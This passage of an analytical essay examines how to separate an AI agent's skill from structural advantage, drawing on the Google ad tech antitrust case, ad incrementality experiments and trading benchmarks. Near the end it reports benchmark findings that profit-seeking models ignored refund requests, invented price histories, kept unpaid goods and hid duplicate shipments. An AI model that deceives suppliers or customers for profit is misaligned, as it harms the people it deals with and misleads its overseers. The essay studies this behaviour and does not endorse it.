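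Whether the resulting accuracy counts as skill depends on when a competent standard agent replaces Google's model. If the agent takes over after training only on ordinary data, it will bid worse than Google's model, and the whole difference counts as skill. If it first trains on the data that First Look produced, it may bid just as well, and most of the difference disappears. A Shapley value would divide the credit between the model and its current access, but it wouldn't measure how much of the model's accuracy came from its access in earlier years.

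A company that bought the trained model would get real forecasting ability, at least until readers' habits changed and the model needed new data. A researcher testing whether Google had invented a better way to bid should compare Google's method with others trained on the same records. A regulator who ended First Look today would not undo its past benefits, because the model would keep what it had learned.

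### Google's defence

Google says that its products succeed because they are good. AdExchanger's *Google Is Found Guilty Of Operating An Ad Tech Monopoly* (2025) quotes Google vice president Lee-Anne Mulholland, who said after the April 2025 ruling that publishers choose the company's tools because they are "simple, affordable and effective". This is Demsetz's argument about large firms, and it could be partly right, because DFP is free for some small publishers and one tool that handles everything is convenient.

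However, publishers' choices are poor evidence of quality when one product comes with access to another. Google let publishers get live bids from AdX only if they also used DFP. A publisher that thought a rival's ad server was better might still have picked DFP to reach the advertisers who bid through AdX, so we can't tell from Google's 91% share of the market for publisher ad servers whether publishers liked the software or put up with it. Publishers also paid AdX about a fifth of their gross revenue for access to demand from Google Ads, so the price of the ad server was only part of what they paid.

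Google also argued that the law does not generally require a company to deal with its rivals. Judge Brinkema rejected this defence. According to Jenner & Block's *U.S. et al. v. Google LLC*, one of her reasons was that Google had given up short-run benefits to weaken smaller competitors over the long run. A company trying only to offer the best product would have had less reason to do this.

Judge Brinkema rejected the part of the government's case that accused Google of monopolising a market for advertiser ad networks, which match advertisers with websites, because the government hadn't proved that such a market existed. She also declined to find that Google's purchases of the advertising companies DoubleClick and Admeld were anticompetitive in themselves. Mulholland described this as a finding that Google's advertiser tools and acquisitions "don't harm competition". That goes further than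 the ruling on ad networks, since a failure to prove that a market exists doesn't show that nobody was harmed in it.

Still, the rejected claim matters for judging skill because the bidding happens in the advertiser tools. The court ruled against how Google ran the exchange and the ad server. It did not find that Google's bidding models were bad, and nothing in the case rules out that they were the best in the industry and that Google also tilted the auctions in their favour.

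### The US and European remedies

On 2 September 2026, Judge Brinkema decided what Google must do about the violations. PPC Land reports that her two-page order rejected all three of the government's structural proposals: a sale of AdX, publication of the code DFP uses to make its final choice, and a possible later sale of the rest of DFP. She accepted most of the behavioural remedies the two sides had proposed, with changes, but the order did not list them.

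Early reports said Google would have to make live AdX bids available to rival ad servers and let publishers set different minimum prices for different bidders. They also said the ruling banned First Look and Last Look for ads on the open web. According to PPC Land, the judge refused to order a sale for practical reasons. No suitable buyer was obvious, appeals could delay any relief for years, the market might change before a sale closed, and disruption could harm small publishers that use DFP for free.

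The court has since unsealed her full opinion. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves Room For Appeal* reports that the Justice Department praised the decision but did not rule out appealing the refusal to break up the business. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* counts the case as the US government's third failure in three attempts to break up a large technology company.

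The two sides had disagreed about how closely to monitor Google. Google (2025) first proposed three years of monitoring by a trustee, and later offered six. It also offered to give all exchanges' bids equal speed and data, and not to vary its revenue share based on which ad server a publisher used. The government wanted ten years of restrictions on delays to rivals' bids, changes to the data they receive, differences in price and changes to Google's algorithms. These are mostly the structural advantages that trading firms compete for. A ban on First Look and Last Look alone would do little if Google could still favour AdX by answering its requests a few milliseconds sooner.

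The European Commission has treated the same conduct more severely, fining Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 for abusing its dominant position between 2014 and 2025. According to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*, the Commission found that DFP gave AdX an unfair advantage in bidding and that Google Ads steered most of its demand to AdX. It ordered Google to end these practices and propose how to address its conflicts of interest.

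Google offered to change its products but offered no sale, and in January 2026 it asked an EU court to annul the decision. The Commission had concluded that rules on conduct would not be enough, because Google had repeatedly changed its practices to avoid detection while keeping their effects. *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026) contrasts the US ruling with the Commission's view that only a sale of part of Google's services would solve the problem.

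If the Commission is right about Google's past behaviour, researchers can't assume that an advantage ended when Google stopped using the name for it. AdX's win rate could stay the same after a rule change either because its bids were good or because a different practice had replaced the old one.

### What win rates before and after could reveal

The ban on First Look and Last Look probably won't produce a useful comparison, because Google had ended both long before the order. Its own proposal was to promise not to rebuild them. Google made its earlier changes several at a time. In 2019 it moved AdX to auctions in which winners pay their own bids and also introduced Unified Pricing Rules, so a change in AdX's win rate that year could have come from either, or from bidders learning the new format.

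Google removed Unified Pricing Rules in December 2025, nine months before the order, so publishers can again set a higher minimum price for AdX. If AdX won less often at publishers that did so, the drop would measure the effect of the minimum price. Comparing these publishers with the rest would still be risky, because publishers that already have good offers from elsewhere are more likely to raise AdX's minimum price.

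Sharing live AdX bids with rival ad servers could be more informative, because software outside Google's control would then choose among the offers. Suppose AdX offers publishers $0.90 in thousands of auctions where the best rival offer is $0.88. It should win nearly all of them under any neutral ad server. If it won most of them in DFP but far fewer elsewhere, or won in DFP even when its offer was lower, the ad server would be affecting the result. The cleanest test would have one publisher randomly assign half of its ad spaces to DFP and half to a rival ad server, so that readers and pages were alike.

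The same remedy would test Google's claim about quality. If publishers can get AdX bids through any ad server and still choose DFP, it will be easier to believe that they like the product. But switching is expensive, so they might stay with DFP even if they consider it worse.

Researchers will need to count auctions won rather than ads displayed. From 17 February 2027, Google's publisher tools will count a banner ad when it starts to appear on the reader's screen, rather than when it begins to download. Recorded impressions will fall on that date even if the same bidders keep winning the same auctions.

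Replaying old auctions would avoid some of these problems. An analyst with the exchange's records could keep every bid the same, apply neutral rules and count how many winners change. The analyst could also put a different bidding program into the same auctions. Suppose both programs spend the same amount per dollar of advertising value that they win, so that neither gets ahead by overbidding. The table gives their wins in 1,000 auctions. (The numbers are invented.)

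| Bidding program | Wins under the old rules | Wins under neutral rules |
|---|---|---|
| Google's program | 600 | 450 |
| Competent standard program | 540 | 400 |

A before-and-after comparison of Google's program would show that it lost 150 wins when the rules changed. The standard program lost 140, so this is a good estimate of the structural advantage. But the comparison doesn't establish whether the remaining 450 wins reflect skill. For that, the analyst needs the second row, which shows that a standard program would have won 400 of these auctions anyway. Google's program wins 50 more auctions than the standard one under neutral rules and 60 more under the old ones, far fewer than its record of 600 would suggest.

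A replay has its own weakness, because it assumes everyone would have bid the same amounts under different rules. Without Last Look, buyers on AdX would have had to guess their rivals' bids, which could have made their own bids higher or lower. Rivals would no longer have feared being left with the worst ad slots, so they might have bid more, which would have reduced AdX's wins. The true effect of the rules could therefore be larger than the replay implies.

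Several companies now have a financial reason to make such estimates. In October 2025 a federal court in New York ruled that companies suing Google there can rely on the Virginia findings instead of proving the conduct again, but they still have to prove how much it cost them. Teads, which is seeking damages, alleges that rival exchanges would have won another 6.88 trillion impressions between 2017 and 2023 if Google Ads had bid on outside exchanges as its competitors do. It says this is more than a quarter of the volume that rivals would have had, which means they would have won at least a third more than they did. The estimate depends on what Google Ads would have bid on those exchanges.

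Even a reliable figure for lost impressions would measure the effect of steering demand, not the quality of anyone's bids. It would also leave out what Google's models learned from the auctions they won. If the 50-win gap in the table shrank over several years of neutral rules, as rival programs collected data they had previously missed, that would suggest this learning had contributed to the gap. A gap that persisted after rivals had caught up on data would more likely reflect a better bidding method.

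## Whether the sales credited to ad-buying agents were caused by them

An ad-buying agent can bid well in every auction and still waste its owner's money, because the people who see the ads might have bought the product anyway. Incrementality refers to the sales that an ad caused.

Products such as Meta's Advantage+ and Google's Performance Max automate much of ad buying, including choosing audiences and dividing the budget. They are machine-learning systems built for advertising, not language-model agents. The company that runs each product also sells the advertising space and usually counts the sales.

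### Why rewarding sales leads to the wrong ads

A platform typically credits an ad with a sale if the buyer clicked on it in the previous week or saw it in the previous day. An agent rewarded for credited sales does best by finding people who are likely to buy, whether or not the ad affects them. Suppose each sale brings in $30 of profit. (The numbers are invented.)

| | Regular customer | New visitor |
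|---|---|---|
| Chance of buying without the ad | 10% | 1% |
| Chance of buying with the ad | 10.5% | 2% |
| Value of the ad if every sale counts | $3.15 | $0.60 |
| Value of the ad if only caused sales count | $0.15 | $0.30 |

The agent would bid about five times as much to reach the regular customer, although the ad has twice the effect on the new visitor. This would happen even if nobody programmed the agent to pursue sales its ads didn't cause, because its reward doesn't distinguish them from sales its ads did cause.

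*Incrementality Bidding and Attribution* (2022) proposes basing bids on the ad's causal effect, as in the last row of the table. Estimating that effect is harder than predicting purchases because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the ad. An agent can learn it most reliably if someone withholds ads from some people at random.

### Reported and incremental return

Suppose an advertiser picks a million people and randomly assigns half of them to a holdout, a group that will not see the campaign. An agent spends $80,000 advertising to the other half. (These numbers are also invented.)

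| | Eligible for ads | Holdout |
|---|---|---|
| People | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Purchases at $50 each | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| Total sales | $600,000 | $500,000 |
| Sales the platform credits to the ads | $400,000 | none |

The platform credits the ads with $400,000 in sales on $80,000 of spending, a return of $5.00 per dollar. The group eligible for ads bought only $100,000 more than the holdout, so the incremental return is $1.25 per dollar. If the advertiser keeps 40 cents of each dollar of sales before paying for ads, the campaign lost $40,000, whereas the platform's figure implies a profit of $80,000.

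### What each method assumes

A randomised holdout is the strongest method, because only chance and the ads can make the two groups differ. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) describes how Facebook runs one. When the campaign's ad would win an auction to reach someone in the holdout, Facebook shows that person the runner-up's ad instead. The holdout therefore sees what it would have seen if the campaign had never run, which could include a competitor's ad. This works if nobody in the holdout sees the campaign elsewhere and other advertisers don't change their bids in response to it.

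Many people in both groups would never have seen the ad, perhaps because they didn't open the app that month, and their purchases add noise to the comparison. With ghost ads, the platform records each time someone in the holdout would have seen the ad, so an analyst can compare those people with the people who did see it and leave out everyone else. If a fifth of the audience would have seen the ad, a comparison of everyone needs about five times as many people to be equally precise. Ghost ads work only if the platform identifies would-be viewers in the same way in both groups.

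In a regional test, the advertiser turns off ads in some regions and compares total sales there with sales in regions where the ads keep running. This doesn't require tracking individuals, and the totals can include purchases in physical shops. The test assumes that sales in both sets of regions would have followed the same trend if the ads had kept running everywhere, as in difference-in-differences. With few regions, one local storm or new competitor can distort the result.

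All three methods compare total sales, regardless of where people buy. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) explains that this stops an advertiser from counting sales that an ad merely moved from one seller to another. It also gives cost and engineering work as the reasons advertisers don't test every campaign.

Statistical matching compares people who saw the ad with similar people who did not, and requires no holdout. It assumes that the data include everything that affected both who saw the ad and who bought. That assumption is hard to satisfy when the platform chose the viewers because it expected them to buy.

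### eBay's search ads

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) tested the ads that eBay bought on search engines. When eBay stopped advertising on searches for its own name, about 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through the free search results. People who typed "eBay" were already trying to reach the site, and these ads had no measurable short-term benefit.

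For other search terms, eBay turned off ads in a random selection of the 210 US media markets. Ordinary statistical estimates of the return on investment had exceeded 1,600%, even with controls for time and place. The experiment's estimate was −63%, meaning each dollar of advertising brought back about 37 cents of profit. New and infrequent customers responded to the ads, but eBay spent most of the money on frequent customers whose purchases the ads did not affect.

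These findings may not apply to less famous companies. A small shop that stops advertising can't count on appearing in the free search results, so it would probably lose more customers than eBay did. But the eBay study is good evidence that sales can follow ads very closely without depending on them.

### Matching against experiments at Facebook

Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues found in a 2018 study that detailed data could not reliably replace a holdout, although advertisers often hope it can. They applied matching and similar methods to 15 Facebook campaigns that also had randomised holdouts. In half of the campaigns, the estimated increase in purchases was off by a factor of three whichever method they used. Most errors were overestimates, but some were large underestimates.

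*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) repeated the comparison with 663 experiments from late 2019 and early 2020. The researchers had more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user, more than most advertisers could get. They tried matching and a newer machine-learning method that predicts both who sees an ad and who buys. The table gives the median estimate from each method of the increase caused by the ads.

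| Outcome | Experiment (%) | Machine learning (%) | Matching (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29 | 83 | 173 |
| Middle steps, such as adding to a basket | 18 | 58 | 176 |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5 | 24 | 64 |

An advertiser can't correct these estimates by dividing them all by the same number, because the machine-learning median is about three times the experimental median for early steps and nearly five times for final steps. Both methods did worse on campaigns aimed at people who had already dealt with the advertiser, where one would expect the most buyers who would have bought anyway.

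Gordon and his co-authors blame the data more than the methods. Who sees an ad depends on details of each auction that platforms typically don't store, so even a perfect method wouldn't have the information it needs. His co-author Moakler worked at Meta, which offers its own holdout tests and could benefit if matching looked unreliable, but the experiments would have shown matching performing poorly whoever ran them.

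Advertisers can also run experiments on some campaigns and use the results to correct the sales credited to the rest. *Attributed, But Not Incremental* (2026) compared such corrections with 18 rounds of experiments in up to eight markets. The best version reduced the error in credited sales by 91%. For commercial reasons the study gives only relative errors, so readers can't tell whether the remaining 9% of the error is small enough to ignore.

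### How large a test has to be

Even a perfect holdout may be too small to detect the sales that advertising caused. *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2013) analysed 25 online experiments by large US retailers and financial firms. The typical retail campaign cost 14 cents per person. At a profit margin of 50%, it had to raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a 25% return. Average sales were $7 per person, but the standard deviation was $75, because most people bought nothing and a few bought a lot.

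With N people in each group, the expected t-statistic is

t = √(N/2) × (effect ÷ standard deviation).

For two groups of a million, this gives √500,000 × (0.35 ÷ 75) = 3.3, enough to show that the ads had an effect. For two groups of 100,000, it gives about 1.0, and the test would fail to detect this profitable campaign's effect about three times in four.

Showing that the ads made money is much harder. Even with two million people, the 95% interval around the 25% return would run from about −49% to +99%. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015), the published version of the study, reports that the median interval across the experiments was more than 100 percentage points wide. Lewis and Rao estimate that telling a 15% return from a −5% one typically takes at least hundreds of millions of person-weeks of data.

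The same arithmetic explains why matching goes wrong so easily. In another of Lewis and Rao's examples, an ad costs half a cent and each extra sale brings $30 of profit, so the ad pays for itself if it persuades one person in 6,000 to buy. They say that if the people targeted are 10% more likely to buy even without the ad, this difference is 600 times as large as the ad's effect. That is right only if "10%" means ten percentage points. If it means a relative increase, such as from 2% to 2.2%, the difference is 12 times the ad's effect, and the estimate will still be badly wrong unless matching removes nearly all of that difference.

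Lewis and Rao warn that their figures may not apply to small firms or new products, where an ad can have a larger effect relative to ordinary sales.

### Automated campaigns at Meta and Google

The largest public comparison of automated and manual buying is in *The Meta Report* (2025) from Haus, a company that sells advertising experiments. The report draws on 640 tests that Haus's customers ran on Meta from the start of 2024, mostly by turning ads off in some regions. The average customer spent $14 million a year on Meta.

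By Meta's own figures, Advantage+ returned 2.4% more per dollar than manual campaigns. In head-to-head experiments, its incremental return on sales through the brands' own sites was 12% lower on average, and manual campaigns did better for 58% of brands. Advantage+ also spent 18% less per day. Since the first dollars of an ad budget usually bring the highest return, the gap might have been wider at equal spending.

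The 58% is weak evidence by itself because Haus doesn't say how many of the 640 tests were head-to-head. If there were 50, a split at least that favourable to manual campaigns would occur about one time in six even if the two methods were equally good.

Advantage+ was 9% ahead halfway through the tests, then fell behind as the manual campaigns' ads produced more late sales. One would expect this pattern from an agent that finds people who are about to buy. In AdExchanger's *For Meta Marketers, Automation Isn't Always The Advantage (But It's Complicated)*, Olivia Kory of Haus also asked whether Meta's system is so good at finding purchases that it targets "people who are already going to buy". However, 70% of the effect of Advantage+ was on new customers, compared with 65% for manual campaigns, so it wasn't just advertising to people who had bought before. AdExchanger also notes that the results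 don't cover later improvements to Andromeda, Meta's system for selecting ads.

In Haus's tests of whole accounts, Meta's ads raised the brand's main measure, such as revenue or new customers, by an average of 19%. When Meta counted only sales that followed a click, it understated the ads' effect on the brands' own sites by about 15%. Advertisers who can afford Haus may manage manual campaigns unusually well, which would make Advantage+ look worse than it would at a firm with no specialists.

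Meta has since offered a setting called Incremental Attribution, which steers campaigns towards sales that its models predict the ads will cause. AdExchanger's *Meta hones its AI-based campaign steering for brands that share more data* describes it as working like a one-click holdout test. Haus' *Is Meta's Incremental Attribution Outperforming Standard Attribution?* (2026) measures success by experimental results rather than Meta's reports. Campaigns using the setting earned 0.80 times the incremental return of standard campaigns in the year to June 2025, and 1.26 times in the following year.

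The first figure has an 80% interval of 0.58 to 1.10, so the setting may never have been worse, although Haus calls the change a reversal. The second has an 80% interval of 1.11 to 1.43, or very roughly 1.04 to 1.53 at the usual 95% level, which is reasonable evidence of a benefit. Part of the rise came from a change in which brands ran tests. Brands that sell only through their own sites gained most, at 1.38 times, while those that also sell elsewhere were at 1.02. If the gain is real, an agent's reward can matter as much as its ability to predict purchases.

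Comparable independent evidence on Performance Max is harder to find. Google's *Set up Uplift experiments for Performance Max* describes a test advertisers can run to see what happens when they add Performance Max to their existing campaigns. Such a test can show that adding it helps, but unless the group without it gets the same budget, some of the gain could come from spending more. TechWyse's *Microsoft Advertising Adds Uplift and Upgrade Experiment Types to Performance Max Campaigns* (2026) reports Microsoft's claim that its own product, also called Performance Max, brings an average of 8% more incremental conversions (purchases or other actions the advertiser wants). That claim comes from the seller, and extra conversions are worth having only if they don't cost too much.

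Google's broader response to doubts about measurement is to make experiments cheaper, and it says a test that might once have cost more than $100,000 can now cost $5,000. At Lewis and Rao's 14 cents per person, $5,000 would reach about 36,000 people, and with a holdout of the same size the expected t-statistic would be about 0.6. Google uses Bayesian methods, which can make a small test more useful by combining its data with prior assumptions, but when the data are this weak, the result depends heavily on those assumptions. Firms whose sales vary less, or whose ads have larger effects, would learn more from the same $5,000.

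### When each version reaches different people

Platforms also offer A/B tests, which compare two versions of a campaign without a holdout. The platform randomly assigns which version each person is eligible to see, but its targeting system then determines who actually sees it. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) gives the example of a landscaper who wants to know whether to advertise beautiful gardens or sustainable ones. The platform might show the sustainability ad mostly to nature lovers and the beauty ad mostly to people interested in crafts and decoration.

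This can make the worse ad look better. Suppose nature lovers respond to the beauty ad 5% of the time and to the sustainability ad 4% of the time, while everyone else responds 1% and 0.5% of the time. The beauty ad is better with both groups. But if nature lovers make up 20% of its viewers and 80% of the other ad's viewers, the platform will report response rates of 1.8% for beauty and 3.3% for sustainability. (The percentages are invented.)

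*Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (Burtch, Moakler and colleagues, 2025) measured how common the problem is. It compared the two groups in each test on 86 characteristics, including age, activity on Meta and the numerical profile that Meta uses for targeting. In 181,890 A/B tests, 22% of the differences between groups were larger than 0.2 standard deviations. In 3,204 tests with randomised holdouts, only 0.16% were.

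Four of the five researchers work for Meta, and the study also serves as Meta's reply to critics. They argue that the different audiences are intentional, because an advertiser wants to know how each version will do when the targeting system delivers it as usual. This is a fair answer for an advertiser choosing between two campaigns to run on Meta. It doesn't help the landscaper, who wants to use the winning message on signs and brochures too. Nor does it help academic researchers, who increasingly rely on these tools, according to *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* (Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues, 2025).

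A test comparing two ad-buying agents can let them reach different audiences, since choosing the audience is part of the agent's job. However, Burtch and colleagues explain that Meta's A/B tests compare sales credited to the ads, while its holdout tests count all sales in both groups. An agent that finds people who were about to buy would therefore win an A/B test even if its ads had no effect.

### The IAB's ranking of methods

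In November 2025 the Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade association, and IAB Europe published guidelines on measuring incrementality in commerce media, which is advertising sold by retailers and other companies with data on what people buy. PPC Land's *IAB releases measurement framework for commerce media campaigns* (2025) describes the guidelines' ratings of four groups of methods.

| Methods | Strength of causal evidence |
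|---|---|
| Experiments, including randomised holdouts and matched regions | Strong |
| Models that predict what would have happened without the ads | Strong to moderate |
| Statistical models of total sales and spending over time | Moderate to weak |
| Quick indicators, including incrementality reported by platforms | Weak |

Under the guidelines, a method can be called causal only if it has a believable estimate of what would have happened without the ads, controls for other influences such as prices and seasons, and finds an effect too large to be noise.

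The low rating for platforms' own incrementality figures is notable coming from an industry body, and is a good reason not to substitute Meta's Incremental Attribution reports for an experiment. But the rating for predictive models seems too generous. These include models that estimate each person's chance of seeing an ad. The matching at Facebook used such estimates, and they were badly wrong even with thousands of pieces of data per user.

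The guidelines also recommend the third group for dividing budgets between platforms, because experiments across several platforms are difficult to run. Advertisers may have little choice, but relying on this group means some of their largest decisions rest on fairly weak evidence.

### Whether the agent bought better than a simple rule

A holdout shows whether the ads caused sales, but not whether the agent deserves the credit, because a good product and a persuasive ad might have done just as well with a much simpler ad buyer. To find out, the advertiser can randomly divide the audience into three groups. The agent buys ads for the first, a simple rule buys them for the second, and the third sees none. The rule might bid a fixed price for everyone and stop after showing each person the ad five times. The agent and the rule get the same ads, budget, dates and data.

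Continuing the earlier example, suppose each group has 500,000 people.

| | Agent | Simple rule | No ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad spending | $80,000 | $80,000 | $0 |
| Sales the platform credits to the ads | $400,000 | $240,000 | none |
| Total sales | $600,000 | $620,000 | $500,000 |
| Incremental return per dollar | $1.25 | $1.50 | |

The agent did much better than the rule in the platform's figures, but its campaign increased sales by $100,000, while the rule's increased them by $120,000. By the definition of skill used here, the agent's contribution is therefore −$20,000.

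The group without ads, or holdout, shows whether either buyer was worth paying for. It isn't needed to choose between the two, since their total sales are directly comparable. If the two campaigns have different audiences, each needs its own holdout. *Designing Experiments to Measure Incrementality on Facebook* (Liu, Bettaney and Chamberlain, 2018) works out how many people such a test needs.

Detecting an agent's advantage over the rule can require a very large sample. If the agent improves on the rule by 7 cents per person, a fifth of the 35-cent effect in Lewis and Rao's example, a direct comparison would need 50 million people to reach an expected t-statistic of 3.3. It would need 200 million if each campaign had its own holdout of equal size. Few advertisers could do this alone, though many could pool their results, as Haus's customers in effect did. The test also has to run long enough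 for the agent to learn and for late sales to arrive; Haus's comparison would have favoured Advantage+ if it had stopped halfway.

*Lift-Based Bidding in Ad Selection* (2015) reports an experiment of this kind with two bidding programs. One based its bids on how likely a person was to buy or take some other desired action, and the other on how much the ad would raise that likelihood. On the same budget, the first program raised one advertiser's number of actions 11.2% above what it would have been without ads, and the second raised it 28.7%.

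However, the second program was less profitable for the company running it. The advertiser paid for each action credited to the ads, and the program had to spend more on ad space to get the same number of credited actions. A company paid this way has a reason to keep using the worse bidder.

A later live test, reported in *A Real-World Implementation of Unbiased Lift-based Bidding System* (2022), found a much smaller benefit. People reached by a simple version of the second approach made about 1% more visits than those reached by a conventional bidder. This improvement could still matter commercially, because the total effect of the ads was probably small too.

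The agent and the simple rule should have the same data, because data can account for much of an agent's performance. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data* (2022) reports experiments within the campaigns of hundreds of thousands of advertisers on Meta. The median cost per incremental customer was $43.88 when Meta could use data about what people did on other websites and apps, and would have risen to $60.19 without it. If only the agent had this data, the comparison would credit it with a saving of up to $16 per customer that came from the data.

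## How wrong credit distorts oversight and capability assessment

An advertiser who credits an agent with a saving that came from the data the agent could use will expect too much of it once that data is gone. Investors, regulators and people who test AI systems can make the same mistake with any deployed agent, especially after a run of profits.

### How little a profit can show

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that an agent is skilled, and that a skilled agent makes a profit in 90% of quarters. If the agent makes a profit this quarter, Bayes' rule gives the new chance that it is skilled:

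P(skilled | profit) = (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × u)

In this invented example, u is the chance that an unskilled agent would also have made a profit. If u is 30%, the profit raises the estimated chance that the agent is skilled from 20% to 43%. If low fees or a fast data feed lift u to 80%, the estimate rises only to 22%. The same advantage would help a skilled agent too, but even if a skilled agent made a profit in 98% of quarters, the estimate would be only 23%.

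| Profitable quarters in a row | Chance of skill if u is 30% | Chance of skill if u is 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 43% | 22% |
| 4 | 95% | 29% |
| 8 | over 99% | 39% |

The table assumes that one quarter's luck doesn't affect the next. An evaluator who doesn't know about the advantage will use the wrong column, and the error grows as the record gets longer. After a profitable year, this evaluator would be 95% sure that the agent is skilled, when the evidence supports only 29%.

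### Records that do not carry over

An owner who mistakes structural advantage for skill may give an agent more money or less supervision than its judgement warrants. The best-documented cases are trading tests on past prices. According to Sury's *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, *Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found that some language-model strategies returned thousands of percent on historical data. On data from after the model's training cutoff, the best agents lost at least half their performance, and many had returns statistically indistinguishable from zero.

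Sury attributes the drop to memory, but Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* that market conditions also change after the cutoff. The cause matters less to an investor deciding how much money to commit, because either way the record did not carry over past the cutoff.

Test scores can also give an agent too much freedom. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) argues that permission to trade or manage budgets already depends, openly or not, on tests of knowledge and coding. Such tests measure what an agent can do under ideal conditions, not whether it respects its limits when information conflicts or someone tries to mislead it. Trading profits at least come from the job itself, but profits earned on good terms in a calm market also don't show whether the agent would respect its limits in harder conditions.

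The investing app Public limits its agents without having to judge their skill. A customer describes a strategy, the AI turns it into fixed rules, and the agent can trade only within those rules once the customer approves them (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*). If the rules make money, much of the credit belongs to the customer who thought of the strategy.

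### Capable agents with poor records

An agent tested at a disadvantage can look worse than it is. Suppose high fees mean that a skilled agent makes a profit in only 40% of quarters and an unskilled one in 5%. If an evaluator initially puts the probability that an agent is skilled at 20%, a losing quarter should lower that estimate to about 14%. An evaluator who assumed ordinary terms, under which a skilled agent profits in 90% of quarters and an unskilled one in 30%, would lower it to about 3%.

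A setting meant to help a model can put it at a disadvantage. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* has models run a simulated vending machine for a year and scores them on their final bank balance. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 did much better at "High" effort than at "Max", though still worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. At Max it used about five times as many reasoning tokens, so its memory filled up and the harness had to condense it more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that the model forgot too much, which is plausible but untested. Anyone who tested the model only at Max would have underrated it.

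Fees put the agents in one of Barton and colleagues' two systems at a severe disadvantage. The real-money tournament charged 2.3% on every swap, so a token had to rise by about 4.7% before an agent could buy and sell it without a loss. Only 16.2% of the accounts finished with a profit, but this is weak evidence of how the same model would do on an ordinary exchange.

The futures system mostly gave its agents easier trading conditions than a real exchange would. In its simulated accounts, orders always filled at the current price, agents paid no funding charges, and liquidation came about twice as late as it would have on Hyperliquid. Even so, between 8 June and 26 July the agents lost $148,000 before fees, or $217,000 with a fee of 0.055% on each side of a trade. In a four-day comparison in August, 41% of their completed trades made money, against 50% for a sample of Hyperliquid's retail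 traders, though the sample came from a leaderboard that may have left out people who had already lost their money. Losing money under these easier conditions is still much better evidence of poor trading than losing it in the tournament.

Sometimes an evaluator can't tell whether a test was unfair. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an AI shopkeeper in the company's San Francisco office that lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. That test could seem unfair because most shops don't have customers who manipulate the shopkeeper for fun, but many shops do deal with fraud. Anthropic later ran the shop again with a different model and different tools, so a change in results can't show how much better the model was.

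### Correcting the agent or correcting the rule

A regulator who misjudges the cause of a problem may correct the wrong thing. The replacement test can help here too. If very different agents behave the same way in the same position, the rule is more likely to be the problem than the agents are. Hundreds of wallets profited from Polymarket's old settlement price, and banning them one at a time would have left the incentive in place. Likewise, a better bidding model would not have fixed the auctions that Google's exchange and ad server biased.

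If only some agents misbehave under the same rules, the rules can't be the whole explanation. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports on a version of the vending test in which several models compete. Over six games, Claude Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds. In one game it reasoned that ignoring refund requests would save money and tokens because there was no clear penalty. The missing penalty is a flaw in the rules, but GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same rules, paid $655 in refunds and still won. If Andon Labs added a penalty, Opus 5 might start paying refunds without becoming any more honest in settings without one.

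Owners can also waste effort improving a model's reasoning when its settings cause the risk. Barton and colleagues found that agents in the futures system used a median leverage of 5 for both the least volatile coins and the most volatile, which were nearly six times as volatile. Liquidations rose from 0.7% of positions in the least volatile group to 4.3% in the most volatile. Prompts that required an agent to state how far the price could move before liquidation did not help. The exchange liquidated 5.8% of positions where the agent had stated this distance and 1.2% of the others.

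Stating the distance probably didn't cause the extra liquidations, since agents seem to have stated it more often when they were about to take a large risk. But stating it didn't restrain them either. Barton and colleagues conclude that the fix belongs in the software that places the orders. A leverage limit that tightened as volatility rose would work regardless of what the model wrote.

### What choosing by profit rewards

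An owner with many agents may keep the most profitable ones and copy them. If skill, structural advantage and luck vary independently and roughly follow a bell curve, then

expected skill above average = profit above average × variance of skill ÷ variance of profit.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the effect of skill on profit has a standard deviation of $10,000 across agents, and the effects of structural advantage and luck each have a standard deviation of $20,000. Skill then accounts for a ninth of the variance in profit. If an agent made $60,000 more than average, about $6,700 of that comes from skill, and about $26,700 each from its advantage and from luck. If the copies trade on the same terms, they will keep the advantage but not the luck, so the next round of selection will reward the advantage again.

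Finding an advantage that a standard agent might have missed can take skill, but the owner may not want that skill. In September 2026 Andon Labs tested three newer models and published the results in *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*. None colluded with rivals, but all three deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 made it a written policy to hide duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol earned the most, with an average final balance of $14,428. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) reports that researchers at Harvard Business School also found a "broad pattern" of misconduct when agents had to maximise profit in a simulated vending business.

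These tests are good evidence that agents chasing profit will sometimes cheat, but weaker evidence that choosing the most profitable agent selects for cheating. Refunds cost GPT-5.6 Sol only about $109 a game, and it beat the model that avoided them. Opus 4.8 behaved better than several earlier Claude models and earned less, but its memory problem could explain the lower earnings. A final bank balance doesn't show how much of the money came from good stock and prices and how much from lying to suppliers.

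### The evidence that *The Alpha Illusion* asks for

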